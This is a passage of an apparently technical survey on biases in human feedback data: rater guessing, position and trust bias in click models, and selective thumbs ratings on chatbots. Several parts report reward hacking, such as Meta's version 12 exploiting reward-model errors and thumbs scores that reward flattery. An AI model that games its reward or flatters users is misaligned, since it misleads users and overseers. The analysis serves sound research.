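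The difficulty of the choice seems to matter more. When Clayton and colleagues repeated a survey after a week, people gave the same answer to simple questions about party and policy 87% to 97% of the time, but made the same choice between candidates only 79.5% of the time. Like choosing between candidates, choosing between two chatbot answers means weighing several qualities. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, drew on 59 surveys and found that answers were almost as unstable even when people knew their preferences and the questions were good. They trace much of the instability to randomness in human choice.

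### A model of guessing

To see what inattention does to a reward model, suppose that a rater reads attentively with probability a and otherwise guesses. If q is the probability that a guess favours response A, then

P(label favours A) = a · σ(score gap) + (1 − a) · q

Suppose raters read attentively 80% of the time and guess evenly otherwise, so that a = 0.8 and q = 0.5. If 90% of attentive raters prefer A, then A wins 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 82% of the logged comparisons. An ordinary reward model learns a reward gap of 1.52 instead of 2.20.

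| True gap | Attentive raters who prefer A | Recorded share | Learned gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 59.8% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 68.5% | 0.78 |
| 2.20 | 90.0% | 82.0% | 1.52 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 86.2% | 1.83 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 89.5% | 2.14 |

The largest reward gaps shrink most. Even if every attentive rater prefers A, the recorded share preferring A can't exceed 90%, so the learned reward gap can't exceed 2.20. A response with a dangerous mistake may therefore score only a little below a dull one.

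Uniform inattention still preserves rankings. With q = 0.5, the recorded share is 50% when two responses are equally good, and it rises with the true gap. Inattention mainly reduces precision, so a team with a = 0.8 needs about 56% more labels to tell which of two closely matched responses is better.

q depends on how people guess. If careless raters always click the left response, randomising the order brings q back to 0.5 on average. But if they pick whichever response looks more thorough, randomising doesn't help. Suppose two responses are equally good and 80% of guesses favour the one with more headings. That response then wins 56% of the logged comparisons, and the reward model learns to score it 0.24 higher because of its headings.

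### Random votes on Chatbot Arena

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of careless voting on 55,000 public votes from Chatbot Arena. They treated the recorded votes as correct, replaced a share of them with random ones, and recalculated the ranking of 64 models. They report the ranks of three:

| Model | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
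| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the models moved five places in opposite directions, and the third didn't move. Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places at 5% before rising five at 10%. We would expect this erratic pattern if random votes mostly add noise to a ranking in which neighbouring models have similar scores. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so their scores are especially sensitive to a few changed votes.

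By contrast, when Zhao and colleagues replaced 10% of the votes with deliberate votes for a chosen model, each of the three models chosen rose by at least four places. The experiment measures how sensitive the ranking is to bad votes, but it can't show how wrong the ranking is because nobody knows what share of real Arena votes is careless.

### When attention depends on the responses

People probably read long or difficult answers less thoroughly than short, easy ones. Suppose a is 0.95 for short answers and 0.6 for long ones. If the true gap is 1.5 in a short pair and 2 in a long pair, the reward model learns 1.40 for the short pair and 0.99 for the long one. It still scores the better response higher in both pairs, but it wrongly learns a larger gap for the short pair than for the long one.

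Training then boosts the better response more in the short pair than in the long one, when it should do the reverse. With a drift penalty of η = 1, the best possible language model multiplies the odds of writing the better response by e raised to the reward gap. The correct gaps give factors of 4.5 for the short pair and 7.4 for the long one, but the learned gaps give 4.0 and 2.7.

Uneven attention can also reverse a comparison between two language models. Suppose half of the prompts call for long answers, and attentive readers prefer model X on 75% of those and 30% of the short ones, or 52.5% overall. If raters guess more often when answers are long, X might win 65% of the logged long comparisons and 31% of the short ones, or 48% overall. X then appears to be the worse model, because guessing lowers its win rate on long answers more than it raises its win rate on short ones.

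### Losses that allow for wrong labels

If a team knows a, it can build guessing into the loss. With even guessing, the loss for one comparison becomes

−log[a · σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + (1 − a)/2]

When a is 0.8 and the recorded share is 82%, this loss is lowest at the true gap of 2.20. It also limits the influence of any single label. The ordinary loss grows without limit as the reward model disagrees more strongly with a label, but this one never exceeds 2.30.

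Another version keeps the ordinary loss but subtracts part of the loss for the reversed label. If τ is the probability that a label is wrong, here (1 − a)/2 or 10%, the corrected loss is

[(1 − τ) · loss(recorded label) − τ · loss(reversed label)] / (1 − 2τ)

On average, this corrected loss equals the loss on error-free labels. However, because of the subtracted term, a large reward model can lower the loss on a single comparison without limit by memorising that comparison's label, so the correction needs safeguards against overfitting.

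Label smoothing looks similar but has the opposite effect. Wang and colleagues used it to stop reward models from becoming overconfident. It trains the model as if each label had a small chance α of being reversed:

(1 − α) · loss(recorded label) + α · loss(reversed label)

Smoothing with α = 0.1 lowers a recorded share of 82% to a target of 75.6%, which reduces the learned gap from 1.52 to 1.13. It may help a model generalise, but it adds to the shrinkage that guessing causes.

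Both corrected losses depend on the right value of a. An 82% share could come from attentive raters and a true gap of 1.52, or from partly inattentive raters and a true gap of 2.20, and collecting more single labels on that pair won't show which. A team that assumes a = 0.8 when everyone was attentive will exaggerate every gap. Wang and colleagues also object that standard methods for noisy labels assume the same error rate for every example, an assumption that fits preference data poorly.

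### Repeated and known-answer items

Clayton and colleagues estimate the error rate from repeated questions. They assume that each person has a fixed preference and reports the opposite with probability τ, independently each time. Two answers then agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = 1 − 2τ(1 − τ)

An agreement rate of 75% implies that the error rate, τ, is about 15%. The corrected share is (recorded share − τ) / (1 − 2τ), which turns a recorded 65% into 71%. This correction also requires the error rate to be unrelated to people's preferences. Clayton and colleagues found that reliability barely changed with the content of their survey questions, but the same may not hold for chatbot answers of very different lengths.

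For reward models, the assumption of a fixed preference is a bigger problem. If everyone reads carefully and picks A 90% of the time, two answers from the same person will agree 82% of the time. The formula then gives τ = 10% and raises the 90% to 100%, which implies an infinite reward gap. The formula treats all wavering as error, while the Bradley-Terry model uses it to measure how close two responses are. If Jenke and King are right that much of it is a normal part of choosing, this correction will make reward gaps too large.

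Known-answer items avoid this problem because attentive people should all give the same answer. A team can mix in pairs where one response is plainly nonsense. If raters get 90% of these right and pick each response half the time when they aren't reading, then a + (1 − a)/2 = 0.9, so the attentive share a is 0.8. *A Bias-Corrected Estimator for the Crosswise Model with Inattentive Respondents* (2020) uses the same idea in surveys on sensitive topics such as corruption, adding a statement whose true frequency the researchers know.

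The correction assumes that raters give the check items the same attention as the rest, but they can easily spot a nonsensical response even when skimming. Suppose the checks suggest that a is 0.8, but it is 0.6 on long, plausible answers. A true share of 90% then appears as 74%, and the correction raises it only to 80%. The learned gap is 1.39, which is better than the uncorrected 1.05 but still far from the true 2.20.

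Many teams instead use the checks to remove raters. *The Extended Crosswise Model Adjusted for Random Answering* (2024) notes that a single check with two options catches only half of those who answer at random, because the other half guess right. If 200 of 1,000 raters are guessing, one check leaves 100 of them among the remaining 900, and five independent checks would leave about six. The researchers also tried to identify random answers from very short completion times, but an ambiguous control statement and timers that people forgot to stop spoiled some of their measurements.

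### Models of individual raters

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed another approach in 1979: estimate each rater's error rate from how often that rater agrees with others. To see how this works, take pairs on which attentive raters all agree, and suppose everyone else guesses evenly. Two raters with attention rates a₁ and a₂ agree with probability

(1 + a₁ · a₂) / 2

Suppose three raters read attentively 90%, 80% and 50% of the time and otherwise guess between the two responses. The first and second will agree in 86% of cases, the first and third in 72.5%, and the second and third in 70%. An analyst who has only these agreement rates can solve three equations for the attention rates, without knowing the right answers.

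The solution depends on raters making their errors independently. Suppose the two less attentive raters both pick the longer response whenever they aren't reading, and length has nothing to do with quality on these pairs. Their agreement with each other rises from 70% to 75%, while their agreement with the most attentive rater stays the same. The equations now give attention rates of 80%, 89% and 56%. The best rater appears less reliable than the second because the model attributes the extra agreement to careful reading.

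Stable differences in taste cause a similar problem, because a careful rater who likes brief answers will look unreliable in a group that likes long ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore doubt that agreement can identify careless votes on open-ended questions, where careful people disagree too. They suggest comparing how each user ranks the models overall, since people who differ on single answers tend to agree more on which models are better. This requires many votes per person and a user identifier, and the fields listed for LMArena's 2025 release don't include an identifier.

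### Errors caused by shared working conditions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that working conditions could also make raters' errors correlated, since raters often work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same distressing material. They hypothesise that sustained strain leads raters to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. This strain might carry over from reviewing harmful content or come from upsetting prompts in the comparisons themselves.

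They calculate that if 20% of labels come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to pick the validating response, the overall share of labels favoring that response would rise by 3 points. Two equally good responses would then differ in reward by 0.12. Correlated errors would also make the data less informative than they appear. With raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters would provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

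These numbers are illustrations, not measurements. One prediction to test in the paper's audit plan is that a rater's preference for validating responses grows with their total exposure to distressing content. Testing this requires records that only the companies and their contractors hold. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not preference ranking.

If distressing work changes how raters judge, attention checks are unlikely to reveal it, because a strained rater can still read every word and answer consistently. A direct test would randomly assign the same pairs to raters before and after a block of distressing work.

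### Weighting by attention

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) could help if the log recorded whether the rater read each pair attentively. The propensity is the probability that a rater reads both responses well enough to judge them. Suppose raters do this for 80% of short pairs and 40% of long ones. The analyst would keep only the attentive labels and weight them by 1.25 for short pairs and 2.5 for long ones, which restores the original mix of lengths. But an ordinary log contains a label for every pair and no record of attention, so the analyst can't tell which labels to discard.

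Reading time is an ambiguous substitute because a quick choice may come from a careless rater or from a careful one who found the answer obvious. *ResponseRank* (2025) tried using response times to measure preference strength, comparing times only within the same rater and between texts of similar length. The signal was weak in its data, with or without these restrictions.

Even a perfect record of who read to the end might not be enough to correct the bias, because the decision to stop can depend on the rater's judgement. Suppose 80% of raters prefer A. Half of them see early on that A is better and stop, while only a quarter of those who prefer B stop early. If the early stoppers' labels are discarded, A's share falls to 73%. Every label on this pair has the same estimated propensity, 55%, so weighting leaves the share at 73%. Stopping depends on the preference, which violates ignorability,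 and in this example the discarded labels were correct.

An interface can log whether each response was fully visible and for how long, and researchers can ask some randomly chosen raters to read both responses in full before they choose. Without these logs, an analyst has to infer attention from behaviour, as web search researchers do for results far down a page.

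## Lists of responses and the examination models of web search

A search engine usually records which results people clicked but not which ones they read. A result without clicks may be useless, or it may sit so far down the page that nobody saw it. Web search researchers have worked on telling these cases apart since the 2000s. Their methods matter for reward models when a chatbot offers a list of responses instead of a pair.

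The usual starting point is the position-based click model. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, write the probability of a click as

P(click) = θ_k · s

where θ_k is the probability of examination, meaning that a person looks at position k at all, and s is the probability that the response there satisfies someone who looks at it. Examination is the propensity in this model.

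Suppose a chatbot offers three drafts. All users look at the first, 50% look at the second and 25% look at the third. Two of the drafts are equally good, and each would get a click from 40% of the users who look at it. If one appears first and the other third, 40% of all users click the first but only 10% click the third. Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) counts each click in third position 1/0.25 = 4 times, which brings the third draft's rate back to 40%. IPS weights only clicks, so the analyst never has to decide why a draft wasn't clicked.

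For ranking, the ratios between the examination rates are enough, because halving all the rates doubles every estimate and leaves the order unchanged. A reward model may need the rates themselves. Suppose an engineer defines the reward as the log-odds of satisfying a reader. Two drafts that satisfy 80% and 40% of readers then differ in reward by 1.79. If people look at the first position only 80% of the time and the engineer assumes 100%, the estimates become 64% and 32%, and the difference shrinks to 1.33.

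### Estimating how often people look

The most direct way to estimate how often people examine each position is to shuffle the list. Average quality is then the same in every position, so differences in click rates must come from examination. If three positions get click rates of 30%, 15% and 7.5%, their examination rates are in the ratio 1 : 0.5 : 0.25. The standard error of the last figure is about 0.03 with 1,000 shuffled lists and about 0.01 with 10,000. The method assumes that position affects whether people look at a response but not what they think of it.

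Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, object that shuffling results puts irrelevant ones at the top of the page and that a team has to repeat the experiment whenever users change their habits. The first objection is weaker for drafts sampled from one model, because they have no established order to disrupt.

Random swaps disturb the page less. The software sometimes swaps the top result with the one in position k, and the analyst compares how often people click the original top result in each position. Because the result's quality is the same in both positions, the ratio of the click rates estimates the ratio of the examination rates.

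Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, get the same information from A/B tests that companies already run, in which software assigns each query at random to one of two ranking programs. If one program would put a result first and the other would put it third, the assignment works like a random swap. No query has to occur twice, because the analyst can work out afterwards where the other program would have put the result. This is useful for chatbots, whose users rarely type the same prompt. The choice of program must not depend on the query or the user, so a test that gives a new ranker only to paying customers would not qualify.

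Agarwal and colleagues compared their estimates with those from deliberate swaps on two real systems. They collected about 53,000 queries, half of them for the swap experiment, on the full-text search engine of arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. The two sets of estimates mostly agreed, and the new method's were more precise. On Google Drive's search, the two rankers gave the same top five results for 75% of queries, which left much less to compare. With 877,689 queries, the estimates still came close to those from swaps.

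Another approach needs no experiment. Ai, Bi and colleagues train two models together on the ordinary click log, one to estimate relevance and the other to estimate examination rates. Each model learns from clicks weighted by the inverse of the other's estimates. The method can adapt automatically to changes in user behaviour.

An error in one model can spread to the other. If the relevance model can't capture what makes the top results good, the examination model will attribute their extra clicks to position. On the Google Drive data, Agarwal and colleagues found that regression-EM, an older method of joint estimation, gave estimates far from the rates found in the swap experiment.

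These methods usually assume that every user has the same examination rates. *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) estimated separate rates for 5,168 users of a commercial search engine. One group looked mainly at the first result, while another read much further down. A correction that accounted for these differences ranked results better than all the methods it was compared with, although only 360 queries had relevance labels for tuning and testing.

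Averaging over such groups is harmless if they like the same responses. But suppose half of users read every draft, the other half read only the first, and a draft would satisfy 20% of the thorough readers and 60% of the others, or 40% overall. In third position it gets clicks from 10% of users. Dividing by the average examination rate of 0.5 gives 20%, half the true figure. No weight can recover what the other half think of a draft in third position, because they never look there. To learn their opinion, the software has to show them the draft in first position.

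Estimating the rates with AI models in place of users would probably make position bias look too small. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that people choosing from a list preferred early positions far more than most language models did.

### Clicks that come from trust

People also click high-ranked results because they are high-ranked, on the assumption that the search engine knows best. This is trust bias. Vardasbi, Oosterhuis and de Rijke (2020), in *When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work*, start from a model in which a person who looks at a result can mistake a bad one for a good one, with a probability that depends on its position. If ε⁺ is the chance that a good result looks good and ε⁻ the chance that a bad one does, then

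P(click) = θ_k · [ε⁺ · s + ε⁻ · (1 − s)] = α · s + β

with α = θ_k(ε⁺ − ε⁻) and β = θ_k · ε⁻. For example, suppose people look at the third position 30% of the time, click every good draft they see there and also click one bad draft in six. Then α is 0.25 and β is 0.05.

A draft that satisfies 40% of readers now gets clicks from 0.25 · 0.4 + 0.05 = 15% of users. IPS with a weight of 1/0.25 estimates that the draft satisfies 60% of readers. The affine correction of Vardasbi and colleagues subtracts β = 0.05 before dividing by α = 0.25, which gives (0.15 − 0.05) / 0.25 = 40%.

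| True quality | Click rate in third position | IPS estimate | Affine estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 20% | 0% |
| 40% | 15% | 60% | 40% |
| 80% | 25% | 100% | 80% |

IPS adds 20 points to the score of every draft in third position. The same bonus at every position wouldn't change the ranking, but readers trust the top position most, so drafts there get a larger bonus. If P(click) = 0.7 · s + 0.3 in first position, weighting by 1/0.7 adds 43 points. A worthless draft there would tie with a draft in third position that satisfies 23% of readers.

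Choosing other weights doesn't help. A weight of 1/0.375 would give the right answer for the 40% draft, but it would put the worthless one at 13% and the 80% one at 67%. The correct weight depends on the quality the analyst is trying to estimate. Vardasbi and colleagues prove that no set of weights works unless moving a response changes its clicks by the same factor whether the response is good or bad, which they consider unlikely enough to ignore.

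The affine correction subtracts from a response's score each time it appears. In third position, a click counts as (1 − 0.05) / 0.25 = 3.8, and an appearance without a click counts as −0.2. In 100 appearances, the 40% draft gets 15 clicks, which add 57, and 85 appearances without a click, which subtract 17, for a total of 40.

The correction requires both α and β for every position. Shuffling alone doesn't provide them, because the average click rate in a position gives one equation with two unknowns. Vardasbi and colleagues estimate them jointly with relevance, which brings back the risk that errors in one model spread to the other. A team could instead include a few drafts that it knows are useless. Their click rate in each position is β, and the shuffled averages would then give α up to a common scale. The published tests of the correction use simulated clicks, so they show that it works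 when people behave as the model assumes, but don't test whether people behave that way.

### When unlimited data are not enough

Suppose draft A always appears first and 40% of users click it, while draft B always appears second and 20% click it. B may be just as good but looked at by only half of users, or everyone may look at it and like it half as much. More clicks collected with the drafts in the same order can't distinguish these explanations, so the quality of B relative to A is not identifiable.

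Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Identifiability Matters*, found exactly when unlimited clicks determine the relevance of all the items, up to a common scale, under the position-based model. They represent each position as a dot and connect two dots if the same item has appeared in both positions. The clicks determine relevance if and only if the dots form a single connected network, which doesn't require every item to appear in every position.

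Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, gives an example of a network in two pieces. Four items appear in two orders, with these click rates:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First order | A: 90% | B: 64% | C: 40% | D: 5% |
| Second order | B: 80% | A: 72% | D: 20% | C: 10% |

If everyone looks at the first position, A satisfies 90% of readers, B satisfies 80%, and people look at the second position 80% of the time. C is twice as good as D. But C could satisfy anything from 40% to 100% of readers, depending on how many people look at the third position, so it might be the best of the four or far behind A and B. Showing C often enough in one of the top two positions would reveal how many readers it satisfies.

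A model can fit the clicks well and still have this problem. In simulations with a network in two pieces, Chen and colleagues trained the joint method of Ai, Bi and colleagues until it predicted clicks almost perfectly, but the correlation between its relevance estimates and the true relevance was only 0.71. Moving a single item to a position in the other piece and collecting clicks on it there raised the correlation to 1.00. Forcing two neighbouring positions to have the same examination rate raised it to 0.975. This second repair requires no new data, but its error grows with the true difference between the two rates.

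Real logs can have the problem on a large scale. Chen and colleagues examined TianGong-ST, a public search log, and treated each combination of position and result type as a separate dot, since the type of result may also affect whether people look. The 20,704 dots fell into 2,900 separate pieces. Describing the display in more detail makes the click model more realistic but leaves fewer items in common between any two conditions.

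This problem is worse for chatbot responses, because the same text rarely appears twice. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) show in *Unidentified and Confounded?* that similar items can replace identical ones. They study two-tower models, in which one neural network scores the content, another scores the display, and a logistic function turns the sum of the scores into a click probability. The Bradley-Terry model adds the order term for pairs in the same way. If items with similar features appear in different positions, and the content score changes smoothly with those features, the data approximately determine both scores.

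In their simulations, models with the right form recovered the position effects without swaps. But they warn that overlap becomes rarer as the number of features grows, and that deep networks can give very different scores to similar inputs. Both warnings apply to reward models, so a chatbot company would be safer showing the same drafts in more than one order.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke also explain why these models often do worse on logs from better search engines. If the model can represent user behaviour exactly, the old system's ordering of results does no harm, just as the choice of pairs does no harm to a correct Bradley-Terry model. If it can't, its errors may be correlated with position. For example, a company might sort drafts using a fact-checking tool whose output is not available to the new model. The model would then attribute clicks to the top position when users had clicked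 because the drafts were accurate. Weighting each record by one over the probability of that item appearing in that position reduces the bias, provided that the old system placed items with some randomness. In the simulations, weighting did not help when the logs had a fixed order, and some bias always remained.

Most methods report a single best estimate, which leaves out this uncertainty. Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis instead train a network to give a range of plausible values for each examination rate and each item's relevance. They acknowledge that the ranges are only a rough guide, because in theory their training objective is highest when every range shrinks to a single value.

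### Why a forced choice does not fit

All the weighting methods adjust each click separately and then average the results. Oosterhuis proves that such a method can be unbiased only if the click probability has the form α · s + β, where s is the response's quality and α and β don't depend on s.

The cascade model describes quite complicated behaviour that still passes this test. In this model, people read from the top and stop at the first draft that satisfies them, so they reach the third only if the first two fail. If each of the first two satisfies 40% of readers, 0.6 · 0.6 = 36% of readers look at the third. If the first satisfies 90% instead, that falls to 6%. The analyst can still use weights, but a single examination rate for third position would be wrong in both cases.

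When people choose one favourite from a list, a draft's chance of winning doesn't rise linearly with its quality. Suppose people read every draft and pick each with a probability equal to its quality divided by the total quality of the drafts on offer, which is known as the Plackett-Luce model. If the other drafts' qualities add up to 0.4, a draft of quality 0.2 wins 33% of the time, one of 0.4 wins 50% and one of 0.8 wins 67%. The relationship is curved because improving a draft also raises the total its quality is divided by, and no adjustment to separate clicks can make it linear.

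With two drafts, this is the Bradley-Terry model, with the reward equal to the logarithm of quality. The ordinary reward-model loss therefore already handles a forced choice between two answers that people have read, and adding examination weights would bias the result. Suppose two equally good answers each win 50 comparisons out of 100. If an engineer applies the menu's examination rates of 1 and 0.5, the second answer's 50 wins count as 100. Its share rises to 67%, and the reward model learns a reward gap of 0.69 when the true gap is zero. If a rater hasn't read the second answer, the choice is partly a guess, which requires a model of guessing.

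Pairwise debiasing, a popular method, applies position corrections to pairs of clicked and unclicked results. It assumes that each position has a fixed ratio of clicks to relevance and a fixed ratio of non-clicks to irrelevance. In the example with an examination rate of 0.25, the second ratio varies with the draft. A draft that satisfies 40% of readers goes unclicked 90% of the time and fails to satisfy 60% of readers, a ratio of 1.5. For a draft that satisfies 80%, the ratio is 4. Oosterhuis proves that both ratios can be constant only if the clicks were already unbiased.

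### Tests on Baidu's search logs

The largest public test of these methods uses logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The dataset covers more than 1.2 billion search sessions from 2022, plus about 400,000 query-document pairs that experts rated for relevance. In its creators' tests, none of four standard corrections did significantly better overall than training on the raw clicks.

In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024), Hager, Deffayet and colleagues found serious flaws in that first test. The original team had taken its examination rates from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's data, and over 20% of the documents were placeholders with no useful content. A random order scored better than all of that team's models. Hager and colleagues cleaned the data, trained on about 1.8 million sessions and tuned every method carefully.

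Position bias was clearly present. Three methods based on documents that appeared in several positions gave similar examination rates, and so did regression-EM, which uses documents with similar content. Correcting for the bias improved the prediction of clicks in every case, but it improved the ranking of documents, as judged by the experts, very little or not at all. The choice of loss function and input features mattered far more.

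The differences were larger among language models trained from scratch with each method. The ranking score, DCG@10, adds up the expert ratings of the top ten results, giving less weight to lower positions.

| Training method | Ranking score (higher is better) | Click prediction loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Single results, no correction | 7.25 | 0.227 |
| Single results, two-tower | 7.46 | 0.218 |
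| Single results, IPS | 6.30 | 0.222 |
| Whole lists, no correction | 8.48 | – |
| Whole lists, IPS | 7.45 | – |
| Whole lists, joint learning | 7.80 | – |

The model trained with IPS on single results predicted clicks better than the uncorrected one, but it ranked documents worse than both the uncorrected model and a random order, which scores about 6.69. The best model had no correction. BM25, an old formula that counts matching words, ranked documents better than every model that Hager and colleagues trained on precomputed features and clicks.

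They discuss several explanations. The experts may value different things than searchers do. The models were trained on top-ten results, but the test documents came from the top thousand, and only 13% of the test queries appeared in the training data. User behaviour may also be more complicated than the position-based model allows. They think a lack of identifiability is unlikely because the different estimates of position bias agreed.

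If experts and users disagree, a correction could work perfectly and still fail this test, so the result doesn't prove that the corrections leave clicks biased. But it shows that better click prediction is poor evidence of a better ranking, and that success in simulations, where the researcher chooses how users behave, may not carry over to a real product. Larger experiments are now practical. The software library *CLAX* (2025) was the first to train on the whole Baidu dataset, although its comparison of ranking quality still used the smaller set from Hager and colleagues.

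### Menus, long lists and collapsed answers

The position-based model suits chatbot interfaces where people judge each response separately and may miss some of them, such as a menu of drafts with a copy button under each, if people can copy several drafts or none. The model can also help when raters sort a long list, with the decision to move a response treated as the "click". For example, raters might drag the best of 20 responses to the top and never reach some of the others. Those responses stay where the software put them, so a low final position doesn't necessarily mean that the rater thought the response was poor.

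If users must pick exactly one draft from a menu, it is better to use a Plackett-Luce model restricted to the drafts they looked at, because drafts that never came into view shouldn't count as rejected.

If a second answer stays hidden until the user presses a button, the log records examination directly, whereas in web search it has to be estimated. But the people who press the button may not be typical. Suppose half of users are hard to please and like any answer 20% of the time, the other half like any answer 60% of the time, and everyone opens the second answer only if the first disappoints them. The second answer would satisfy 40% of all users but only 33% of those who open it, because hard-to-please users open it more often. Opening it automatically for a random sample of users would remove this bias.

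The records needed for correction are easy to keep but hard to reconstruct later. For each list, the log should contain every response, its position, the page layout, and the probability that the software would choose that order. It should also record which responses came into view or were opened, and for how long. If a ranking program sets the order, the company has to keep every version of the program to work out where the other versions would have put each response.

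Menus that got no clicks belong in the log too. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) followed the common practice of dropping Baidu sessions without a click in the top ten. Dropping them doesn't affect methods that only compare clicked results with unclicked ones, but it distorts estimates of how often a response satisfies people. In the sample that Hager and colleagues used, only 47% of sessions had a click. If a chatbot's menus were similar, dropping those without clicks would make a draft that 10% of users clicked appear to have been clicked by 21%.

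A company with these records could run a fairer test than the one on Baidu's data. It would train two reward models on ordinary menus, one with the correction and one without, and check which better predicts the choices of randomly selected users who read every draft in a random order. Both sets of judgements would come from the same population, so a disagreement between users and experts couldn't hide the effect of the correction.

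## Users who choose whether to give feedback

Most chatbots show one answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath it, and most users press neither. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's developers use. Over nine weeks, 372 regular users exchanged about 36,000 turns with it in some 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 turns (0.6%), and about 2% of the conversations contained a rating.

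In this section, the propensity is the probability that a user who has received an answer gives feedback on it. If that probability depends on whether the answer satisfied the user, the ratings have response-rate bias, which can make the chatbot look better or worse than it is.

### Who responds

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) describes a large Google recommender system that showed surveys uniformly to all its users and asked them to rate something they had recently watched, read or otherwise used. About 2% answered, and the response rate rose with the satisfaction score. The response rates were probably compared between groups of surveys, because someone who doesn't answer gives no score.

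Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, assume the opposite for chatbots, that dissatisfied users respond more, but they offer little evidence. They say that in one deployment the ratings implied that 34% of answers were good when the true figure was 83%. Their source is a disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, Gupta and Morandi's *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization* (2025), and its abstract gives no data. They also say that industry surveys find 1.5 to 6 times as much negative feedback as positive, but cite none. Even a reliable count wouldn't show that dissatisfied users respond more readily, because feedback could also be mostly negative if most users were dissatisfied.

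Written comments are more often negative than positive. Nam and colleagues used an AI model to classify the sentiment of the developers' messages and found that about 7% of turns were negative and 1% positive. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found frequent negative feedback and little praise in the later turns of two public collections of chatbot conversations. But users gain nothing by writing "thanks", whereas writing "that didn't work" may get them a better answer. The balance of written comments is therefore a poor guide to who presses a feedback button. The comments can still help to repair individual answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), an AI model fixed 89% of the problems users had raised when it saw their comments and 70% when it didn't.

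Thumbs ratings are also hard to interpret when the share of thumbs-up differs between kinds of conversation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that thumbs-up were more common than average in conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal decisions. Users may have liked these conversations more, or those who liked them may have been more willing to press the button.

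A pop-up survey, a button shown without a prompt and a text box also attract different people, so a company has to measure the direction of the bias separately for each product.

### Thumbs on Meta's chatbots

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta trained 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built separate models to predict, for example, whether users would give a response a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes.

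The thumbs ratings followed patterns that had little to do with response quality. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and saved it for the final, concrete answer, so the thumbs model scored long answers above questions. Users also tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the ratings rewarded flattery. The ratio of positive to negative labels varied widely between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could score well by recognising the task. The models also relied too much on the user's mood in earlier turns.

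The training labels help to explain the first two patterns. The thumbs-up model learns from a 1 if the user pressed the button and a 0 otherwise, so it counts silence as a failure. If only satisfied users give a thumbs-up, the model predicts

P(thumbs-up) = P(satisfied) · P(presses the button, if satisfied)

Suppose a clarifying question satisfies 80% of users, but only 1% of those press the button. A final answer satisfies 60%, and 5% of those press it. The model predicts 0.8% for the question and 3% for the answer, so it scores the less satisfying response almost four times as high. A language model trained to raise this score would learn to stop asking clarifying questions.

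Nie and colleagues judged thumbs-up models unsuitable for direct optimisation by reinforcement learning. But in a small study, their thumbs-up model agreed well with the reward model trained on paid raters' preferences, so they used it as an additional score when choosing which of several generated responses to keep as training examples.

They also cite a failed release, version 12, from November 2024. Meta tested each new version for seven days on randomly chosen users, typically giving the new model to 10% of traffic and the old one to another 10%. It measured breadth, the average share of periods in which a user was active, and depth, the total activity of users who were active at all. Version 12 changed breadth by +0.05% (95% interval −0.40% to +0.48%) and depth by −2.9% (−5.6% to −0.2%). The previous version had raised depth by 18.2%.

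The main reward model had predicted that version 12 would succeed, scoring it above its predecessor on 70.7% of prompts from real users, although on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had exploited errors in the reward model. They don't state how much weight thumbs had in version 12's reward, and no group in the test received a version trained without them, so the failure can't be attributed to thumbs in particular.

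Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. That threshold alone is unreliable, because version 14 scored 68.1% on user prompts and still raised breadth by 8.8% and depth by 11.2%. Version 12's gap between its win rates on user and internal prompts was more unusual, since it was the only release to fall well below 50% on internal prompts.

### Weighting by predicted response rate

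Christakopoulou and colleagues tried to correct for nonresponse in their surveys with inverse propensity scoring (IPS). They built a neural network with two outputs. One predicts how satisfied a user is with an item and is trained only on answered surveys. The other predicts whether the user will answer and is trained on every survey shown. Both use the same features, such as the user's recent activity and location, the item's topic and popularity, the device and the time of day. When the satisfaction output is trained, the loss on each answer is divided by the predicted probability of a response.

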